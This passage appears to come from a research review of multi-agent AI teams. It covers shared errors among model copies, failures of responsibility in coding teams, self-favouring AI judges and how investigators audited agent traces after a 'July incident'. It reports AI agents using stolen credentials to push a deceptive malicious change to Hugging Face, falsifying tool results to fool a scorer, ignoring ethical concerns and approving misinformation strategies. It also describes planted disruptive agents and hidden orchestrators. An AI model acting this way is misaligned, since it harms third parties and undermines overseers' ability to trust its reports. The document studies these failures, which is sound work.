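| Gorbett and colleagues | Models from one family | 0.36 | 0.26 |
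| Kohli | Models from one family | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The rows come from different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. In every row, more closely related models make more similar errors, but distant models also share many errors. Models from different companies can also be similar. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Ignoring the correlation between votes can make a weak result look statistically significant. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. An analysis that treated every vote as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as a single observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

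### How errors grow in different teams

A mistake can also spread when one agent builds on another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing budgets. In the independent team, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without voting or comparing them. In the centralized team, an orchestrator reviewed the subagents' work. Agents in the decentralized team debated as equals, and the hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

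The researchers used the tokens in the traces to estimate how much each structure multiplied errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. This order makes sense because an orchestrator that reads the results before combining them has a chance to stop a mistake.

The factor of 17 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers an independent team gives. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent. Independent teams, for example, failed 63.0% of tasks, and single agents failed 53.4%. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and communication, the error factor did not significantly predict success.

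The results depended more on the task than on any general ranking of structures. On financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel, centralized teams scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, all four team types scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. Kim and colleagues did not separate errors that the orchestrator shared with its subagents from errors that it didn't. An orchestrator running on the same model as its subagents should be better at catching their random errors than systematic errors they all share.

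### People make the same mistakes too

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. This method, called *N-version programming*, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do, using 27 programs for a simple missile-defence system. Students at two universities wrote the programs from one specification, with no communication between the two groups. Each program then ran on a million random inputs.

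According to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, a 2014 survey, the programs in the Knight & Leveson experiment contained very few faults, but some of the same errors appeared in programs written separately. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of relying on separately written programs disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them.

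In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained that programmers who have no contact with each other can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half of all faults are easy, so that a reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that a reviewer misses 35%. The average reviewer misses 20%. Two reviewers working separately both miss 0.25% of the easy faults (0.05²) and 12.25% of the hard ones (0.35²), or about 6.3% overall. If all faults were equally hard, they would both miss 4%. Copies of one model resemble an extreme case, where most faults are either caught by every copy or missed by all of them.

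*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. The agents used 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages to write 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial test. In a million trials, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

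Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Even when programs fail together far more often than they would by chance, a vote can correct many mistakes, especially when each mistake is rare. These programs came from different models or were in different languages, so the experiment doesn't show how much voting would help with three versions from one model.

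Direct comparisons between people and models are rare. Kohli's nine models judged items that 100 people had also labelled. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people, though. Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so the majority could never be wrong. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing labels from the pool, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

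Beaumaster and Schrater studied human judgments of images, emotions and future events. Groups of three people were all wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent: 39 times as often for images and 2.7 times as often for the other two. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three members of a group were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15% if their errors were independent. In the Hanabi test, the expected rate for three copies of Opus 5.5 was also about 0.15%, but all three were wrong 9% of the time. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that accurate people retain more variety than copies of an accurate model.

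In the forecasting data, human forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. Seeing one another's forecasts may have caused some of these shared errors, but the teams may not have been assigned at random, so their members may have been similar from the start.

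### What reduces shared error

Changing only the persona in a prompt does little. Ji tried seven rewrites of the panel's prompts on 120 test items, and 49 items stayed wrong under the original and all seven rewrites. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53% to 59%. It led the panel to correct verdicts on seven items where it had previously declined to give one, but it did not correct any wrong verdicts.

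A copy acting as a sceptic and one acting as an advocate can make less similar mistakes even when they know the same things. The sceptic tends to reject true claims, while the advocate tends to accept false ones. Their disagreements can be useful if someone investigates them, but a vote between the two mostly changes how readily claims are accepted.

Other changes to prompts and settings had similarly small effects. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy a different method for making its estimate, which helped slightly, but the benefit was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most. In Kohli's panel, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. That test changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so it doesn't show the effect of giving each judge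 a different prompt.

Better ways of counting votes cannot add information that the votes lack. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Different models help more, but the benefit depends on how the team uses them. In the Hanabi test, three observers drawn from four Claude models were all wrong at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the members of the mixed teams were individually less accurate. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers of different models, none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the best model. A weaker model can catch something the best one misses, but averaging also includes its mistakes.

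Choosing a model from another family is not enough. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual error rates. Suppose both rates are 20%. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, the difference that Gorbett and colleagues found between families, lowers the joint error from about 10% to 8%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to about 7%. In their measurements, the real benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

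Giving copies different evidence addresses the problem more directly, because a copy can correct a misconception when it reads something that contradicts it. But the evidence must be separate. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite database with two methods of checking its results. Both methods used the same table of status codes, so they agreed perfectly even where the table was wrong. The errors were found only on a second pass, when the results seemed thin and a check of the catalogue's documentation showed what the codes meant.

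Splitting evidence among copies also has a drawback. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups often failed to combine facts that only one member knew. A team might instead let each reviewer reach a verdict from its own sources before seeing anyone else's, then give all the sources to whoever makes the final decision. When there is no evidence to gather, the copies can delay risky actions. In Hanabi, a program that withheld risky hints until it had learned something about the receiver did better in all 30 settings than one that acted on every guess.

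The clearest way to avoid relying on shared opinion is to check work against something outside the model. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler's output with that of GCC, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step however many copies find it convincing. But a test catches only the errors it covers. All the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 random tests, which a program that fails on 387 of every million inputs has about a 93% chance of passing. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both can also contain the same misreading of the specification.

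When no reliable test exists, a team can look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and a team can detect it without knowing the right answer. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was. The check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

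## Whether copies check each other's work

Copies that share blind spots can all miss the same fault, but a team can also miss a fault that any of its members would have recognized. This happens when nobody looks in the right place, or when an agent sees the fault and does nothing about it. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes four copies of Claude Opus 4.7 that were slow to write a working program for a graphics processor. The copy that wrote the code stored some data in an order the hardware could not use. The team's hardware specialist knew the right order, and all four copies could open the code, but none of them read it to check. A single agent produced a correct program much sooner.

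### A team that missed more sepsis cases than one agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of copies is as careful as one copy working alone. In their main task, agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then ran the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

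The agents had two goals that no program could meet together. The safety goal was a safety score of at least 95%, where the score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, so even a perfect program would catch only half the cases. The agents had to decide how much of each goal to give up.

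In the basic team, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a coder. All nine agents ran on the same model. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, scored about 59 points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

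The models ranked differently on a second task, in which agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of them misinformation. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to reach five million views, but the misinformation attracted more readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The test was flawed because only 45 of the articles were genuine, so any full list contained at least 10% misinformation and no program could meet the safety goal, even one that ignored views.

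The third set of tasks consisted of ten requests for consulting proposals, some for harmful projects such as predatory lending. A judge model rated the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, teams on Opus 4.7 scored lower in some conditions, and the gap was smaller for the other models.

A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task does not predict a small gap on another. In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on consulting and sepsis but did not change the gap on news. The large sepsis gaps for Opus 4.6 and later models suggest that this improvement did not last, although the two studies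 organized their teams differently. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap for GPT models, but single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics.

### Where responsibility lapses

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could act. This could happen in the sepsis task if coders who each look after one module never run the whole program on real data, so nobody learns that it sends sick patients home. It could also happen if an agent does find this out but says that someone else should fix it, argues that it doesn't need fixing, or ignores it. *EAIR* (2026), which describes risks in companies' agent teams, calls a required check with no clear owner a *verification vacuum*.

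The researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read the traces for these lapses and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents, even though nine agents had more chances to do so. When teams discovered harm, they were also less likely than single agents to try to fix it.

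Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher on safety than the basic team. The difference fell to 3.9 points when the researchers controlled for whether a run included testing, discovery and an attempted fix, so these three steps accounted for 84% of the gap. The attempted fix mattered most, since runs that included one scored about 36 points higher when the other factors were equal.

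This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but the agents decided whether to test, and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final score when it labelled the traces, which could have influenced the labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation.

The explanation works less well for the news task, where the same three steps reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4. Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. The teams on Mythos Preview never noticed harm, yet they had the smallest gap.

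Another cause may be that dividing the job changed the design before there was any work to check. When Shen and colleagues ran a similar news task, a single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

Even an agent that speaks up may have little effect. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. Single agents refused harmful requests more often than teams did, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap between them. In one software team, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

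### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another and having the manager review everything, but none of these reliably closed the gap. Telling reviewers to test how each module affected the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Shen and colleagues had seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. The growth of peer review during Avalon-M1's training is therefore weak evidence that its companies caught more mistakes.

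Two other remedies were more promising. One was a *safety document*, in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The other was a *safety lead*, a coder who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team on the sepsis task, in percentage points.

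| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

Teams reliably returned to the range of a single agent only when they had both the document and the lead. For Mythos Preview, the two together added 84 points. No score can exceed 100%, so the basic team caught at most about 16% of sepsis cases on average. A perfect program could have caught half of the cases within the budget, so these teams' programs either treated fewer patients than the budget allowed or often treated the wrong ones.

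The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious about their own modules. That would explain why adding the document to a lead helped on most models.

A program can also be too cautious. One that treats everyone catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient, and 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect safety score. The researchers therefore aimed to match a single agent, with or without a reminder about safety, rather than maximize the safety score.

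Making every agent responsible worked less well than making one agent responsible. In one version, every coder was told to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix any safety problem, wherever it came from. In another, coders had to report concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. Neither version closed the gap on the sepsis task.

The results on the other tasks were similar but smaller. For the news program, the lead alone added 1.5 points on average, and the lead and document together added 8.5, about two thirds of the gap. In consulting, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise Opus 4.1's teams above a single agent.

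Asking every agent to watch the others can also reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini make soup together in a computer game. In some games, one copy had hidden instructions to disrupt the work. In the most damaging version, it left ingredients in inconvenient places. The others named it in 97% of those games, but a message that both named it and described the problem appeared in only 31%. Telling the agents to identify who was causing trouble helped in this version, but it cut the output of teams with no disruptive member by 37.5%. A single safety lead might avoid some of this loss because the other agents can concentrate on their own work.

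### A manager on the same model

An overseer may not help much if it shares the inclinations of the agent it oversees. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), for example, an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices, first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. An earlier version lost money, partly by giving employees discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

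Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

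The two agents also missed the same legal problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic attributes these shared weaknesses to the shared model. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not try a manager running on a different model, and such a manager might also have been too eager to please. Anthropic had more success when it told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. This procedure made Claudius consult outside information, while Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model.

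### Whether models favour their own work

A model may also judge work too favorably because the work resembles what it would have written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The researchers measured bias by comparing the rank an answer received from its own model with the average rank from the other seven. An answer ranked second by its own model and fourth on average by the others had a bias of 2.

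All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies could count a strong model as biased for preferring its own answers even when they were better. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer avoids this problem.

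In a smaller test, revealing who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges therefore probably respond to familiar style or reasoning rather than to the author's name. Doctors have not finished rating the answers, so the model that wrote an answer may sometimes be the better judge of it. The study also cannot separate a preference for the same model from a preference for its family.

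A second bias depends on where the work appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user presents it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written after someone had planted malicious instructions in the project.

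Reviewing its own work in the same conversation also made a model worse at recognizing faulty code. When one piece of code worked and another failed, the model rated the working one higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% to 92% of the time when it had just written the code. Simply telling a model that it had written something did not cause this leniency. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result favours having a fresh copy review the work instead of the copy that wrote it.

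A fresh copy can still miss a fault. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked coding agents whether finished code was correct, without saying who wrote it. The agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. By contrast, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 71.9% of known bugs.

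These results can both be true. A reviewer may list five suspicions that include the real bug and still be unable to say whether the code as a whole works. The list helps a person or agent that can investigate each suspicion, but a team that needs a yes or no before it continues also needs a reliable test. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each built on the last. When agents were told from outside that their work had failed and given one chance to repair it, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

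### Separating what writers and checkers see

Controlling what each checker knows can also improve checking. In Waites's document-writing system, the fact-checker can see the sources but the critic cannot. A critic who had read the sources might fill gaps in the draft from memory and overlook an incomplete argument. Human institutions use similar separations, such as blind peer review. Waites's software enforces the separation, whereas a human reviewer can break the rules and look up the author.

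Over 474 writing tasks, the fact-checker examined 733 documents and rejected 52% because at least one claim lacked support. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 from the first draft to the last. About 69% of all tasks were completed, at an average cost of $0.29.

In one task, the fact-checker and the critic caught different problems. The task called for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results with titles, authors and short extracts. The writer first invented themes for the review, and the fact-checker rejected them. A plain list of the results later passed the fact-check, but the critic gave it only 28 points because it was not a review. The writer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which earned 85.

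These results do not show that the separation caused the improvement. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, or with a critic that could open the sources but was told not to. The 52% is a rejection rate, and nobody measured how many rejections were correct. The writer also had to keep revising until the critic's score reached 85, so rising scores were partly built into the process. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so the fact-checker and critic may have shared mistakes.

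Separating what agents know can do harm when finding a fault requires combining their knowledge. The team working on the graphics processor failed because one agent knew the hardware's requirements, another knew the code, and no agent combined the two. Waites's system avoids this problem for factual claims by giving the fact-checker both the draft and the sources. It limits only what the critic sees, because extra knowledge could distort the critic's judgment. The sepsis coders also needed to see the whole program, since a fault in it might not be visible in any one module.

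### Bystanders, the *Challenger* and assigned scope

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their teams with human groups that fail to act on a danger. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had people listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Participants were slower and less likely to get help when they believed others were listening too. They could not see how the others were responding, so each could assume someone else had already acted.

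Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes a different failure. The shuttle broke apart after launch in 1986 because a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights, but Vaughan argued that they and their managers had gradually come to accept it as normal while following their organization's rules. An agent that sees missed sepsis cases and argues that they don't need fixing is also accepting a known danger. But the engineers' standards shifted over years of flights that returned safely, while each sepsis team started with no such history.

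The comparison with bystanders may also mislead because a coder told to write one module may ignore the rest of the program to keep to its task, whether or not it expects anyone else to act. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, since an agent that freely changes other agents' work can also cause harm. In the July incident, one agent likewise reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. The trace labels record whether agents tested, fixed or passed on a problem, but they don't show what a silent agent expected others to do.

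The attempt to make everyone responsible gave every coder permission to fix the whole system, yet the gap remained. This is some evidence against the narrower explanation, because the permission should have helped more if assigned scope were the only obstacle. But a coder who finished early may not have had a complete program to test, so the result does not settle the question. A better test would keep an agent's assignment the same and vary how many others it believed had seen the fault. Agents should act less often as that number rises if they behave like bystanders, but the number should make no difference if they are only keeping to their assigned scope.

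## What people outside the organization can see

When no member of a team reports a problem, outsiders have to find it in the records. An auditor of a human firm reads what employees chose to write down, interviews people who may misremember or protect themselves, and sometimes hears from a whistleblower. The auditor has no transcript of what the employees were thinking. An agent's trace is closer to such a transcript, though its written reasoning may leave out some of what shaped a decision.

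| Evidence | Human firm | Team of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Emails, memos and accounts, with most conversations missing | Traces, messages and files, sometimes nearly complete |
| Interviews | Employees describe events from memory | The owner can restore a copy's context and question it, if the model is still available |
| Auditors | People read a sample of the records | People read a small sample, and AI agents read the rest |
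| Whistleblowers | Any employee can contact a regulator or journalist | A copy needs a way to reach someone outside, and the inclination to use it |
| Repetition | Nobody can run the same year again | The owner can start the same team again from the same prompts |

Repeated runs are the least familiar kind of evidence. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs. They collected many of the runs twice, with identical prompts. The two collections matched almost exactly on one task, but on the other they gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size. One run is therefore only a sample of what a team might do, so an observer with a single record can't tell which parts of it were accidents.

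Outsiders also depend on the owner for most of this evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, so the outside investigators could not question a restored copy or rerun the week's events. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers instead.

### Six days with 1,300 traces

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 traces and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. About 87% of the entries were fragments of some 5,900 files, which agents had split to fit the board. Another 63,000 or so were separate messages. The investigators decoded about 4,500 of the files but opened far fewer.

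The traces were often many millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the whole set would contain about two billion words, which would take a person more than 60 years to read full time. The agents produced all this in under a week, posting about ten messages and files a minute. Nobody could have followed the board closely in real time without software to select what to read.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed subagents. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

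The model searched every trace in twelve sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or thinking of alerting a person. It explained each example it found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, looked up some of the surrounding traces and wrote a report. The investigators read the reports and checked selected passages themselves.

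This was itself a hierarchy of copies, and it could lose information at each handover, as other hierarchies do. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and sometimes failed to highlight the most important findings. One sweep looked specifically for team structures, but the investigators had little time to use its results, so their account of how the agents organized relies largely on message records and selected cases.

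They also had to find out whether the records were complete. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected traces, then about 200 more. On the second, they tried to find which agents had written 15 messages about the attack, and could do so for only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 traces, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators' agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author, and 93 of them to the exact action. The investigators estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The remaining gaps came mostly from traces that ended early or lost a section when an agent's system restarted.

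### What the investigators could not rule out

Wijk and colleagues describe three main problems with relying on AI agents for the analysis. The first is ordinary error. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect they missed others.

The analysis agents' summaries could also be too favorable to the agents they described. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. Such summaries could make the agents look better behaved or better coordinated than they were.

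The most unusual problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A human inquiry would not normally ask the suspects' colleagues to read most of the evidence. A different model would not have had this direct conflict of interest, but it could still have made some of the same mistakes.

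The traces were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The examples were small, obvious tests, and the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer they imagined, not a human reader. The investigators found no extensive falsification, but they could have missed larger or subtler changes.

The times of individual actions were also missing, which makes it harder to tell which agent copied another. The investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent looked up the time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

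OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase many of the others. They accepted no payment. They acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. Auditors face a similar pressure when they depend on a client for access and repeat business.

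Even with these problems, the investigators learned things that outsiders could hardly have learned about a human group. They could compare what agents told one another with what they wrote in private, and check all the traces for signs that any agent had considered raising the alarm. The investigators say they could not have done similar work in the time available without AI. They are less confident in their findings than they would be for an incident small enough for people to read the traces themselves.

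Linking each sentence to its evidence makes such summaries easier to check. *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue via Semantic Bundling* (2026) does this for summaries of messages among AI agents at a fictional property company. The links help a reader check what a summary includes, but not whether it left out something important.

### Shorthand and missing context

Agents may write for readers who already share their knowledge. The founder of the July board wrote a request for help as a string of seven abbreviated terms, and other agents seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had an implicit shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

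Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was a name that usually referred to the founder's successor. They had the successor's messages but had not recognized the successor as an agent.

Training can also compress a model's language. Avalon-M1's agents tended to use fewer articles ("a", "an" and "the") in their reasoning as training went on, though the decline was uneven. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model was saving time under its deadlines. A trace with missing articles is still readable, but the change shows that a model's writing can drift for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

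Agents can also give familiar signs new meanings. Avalon-M1's agents reacted to messages with a thumbs-up about 0.5 times per company early in training and about 8 times at the end, often only to show that they had read the message. An auditor who counted each thumbs-up as approval would greatly overestimate how much the agents had approved.

### What no single trace contains

An observer can understand every trace and still miss what the team is doing. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation. All ten teams failed because, although they discussed rounding, they never agreed whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. For example, 1.4 + 1.4 gives 2 if each number is rounded first and 3 if only the total is. The rounding rule did not belong to any one agent's step, so each agent's code could look reasonable until someone compared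 it with the next agent's.

*Information decomposition* gives this idea a precise form. It divides what two agents' actions A and B reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a sale goes ahead only if their choices differ. All the information about the sale is then synergistic, so an observer has to read both agents' traces to tell whether it went ahead, because one trace alone reveals nothing about the outcome.

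Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this method to test whether a group acts as more than a collection of individuals. Agents played a number-guessing game without exchanging messages and received only limited feedback about the group's result. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that each group had ten agents and had to bring its combined guess close to a target.

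The groups showed synergy even without special instructions, but their members did little to align their choices. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ more consistently in their behaviour, and telling them to think about the others made the group more stable. Groups performed better when they combined redundancy with synergy, meaning that their members shared a direction while doing different things.

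This test works on numbers from a simple game, and nobody has shown that it can find a plan written in ordinary language across hundreds of traces. It also has to account for the biases that copies share. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) points out that these biases alone can make agents on the same model seem coordinated. For example, the 18 agents that chose the same branch name in Anthropic's trial would look like a team that had agreed on it. A fair test therefore needs to compare the agents with copies that could not have influenced one another, and Riedl reports that such baselines do not explain the results.

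### Finding the real structure

The simplest way to find out how a team works is to turn its record into a network. Destefanis and Aste treat both agents and files as points. A message links two agents, a write links an agent to a file, and a read links the file to another agent. Each link has a time, so an observer can follow information from its source to the people or agents that used it. Leaving out the files would hide much of the communication, since one agent can write a file once and many others can read it.

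A few measures then summarize the network. *Silo-Bench* (2026) calculates *communication density* as

D = M / N(N − 1),

where M is the number of messages and N the number of agents. Eight agents form 56 sender–receiver pairs, so 28 messages give a density of 0.5. The figure is the same whether the messages are spread evenly or all go to one agent, so density can't reveal a hub. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) instead follows single claims, recording when agents delegate work on them, revise them, contradict them or merge them. The chain of events that starts from one claim shows how far its influence spread.

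A hub gives an observer one place to start. In Avalon-M1's companies, an observer could read the lead's trace, as the chief executive did. But an agent's title does not always identify the hub. The lead was the agent that others contacted most in 78% of the software teams studied, so in the rest an observer who relied on the title would have started with the wrong agent. When Destefanis and Aste named one agent coordinator, no communication hub formed around it.

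An informal coordinator has no title, and the agent in that role can change within hours. By 11 July, other coordinators had largely replaced the founder's successor. One of them, an agent called JAN183411, began coordinating after getting into Hugging Face's servers and had stopped running by early the next day. An observer who had identified the successor and watched only its messages would have missed much of the attack's coordination.

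The members may not know who directs them, either. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hidden agent edited and redistributed a team's messages. The workers' instructions described them as equal members, and the edited messages appeared to them as automatic policy updates. Those workers could not have told an observer who was in charge. The observer would need the hidden agent's trace or the system's record of who sent each message.

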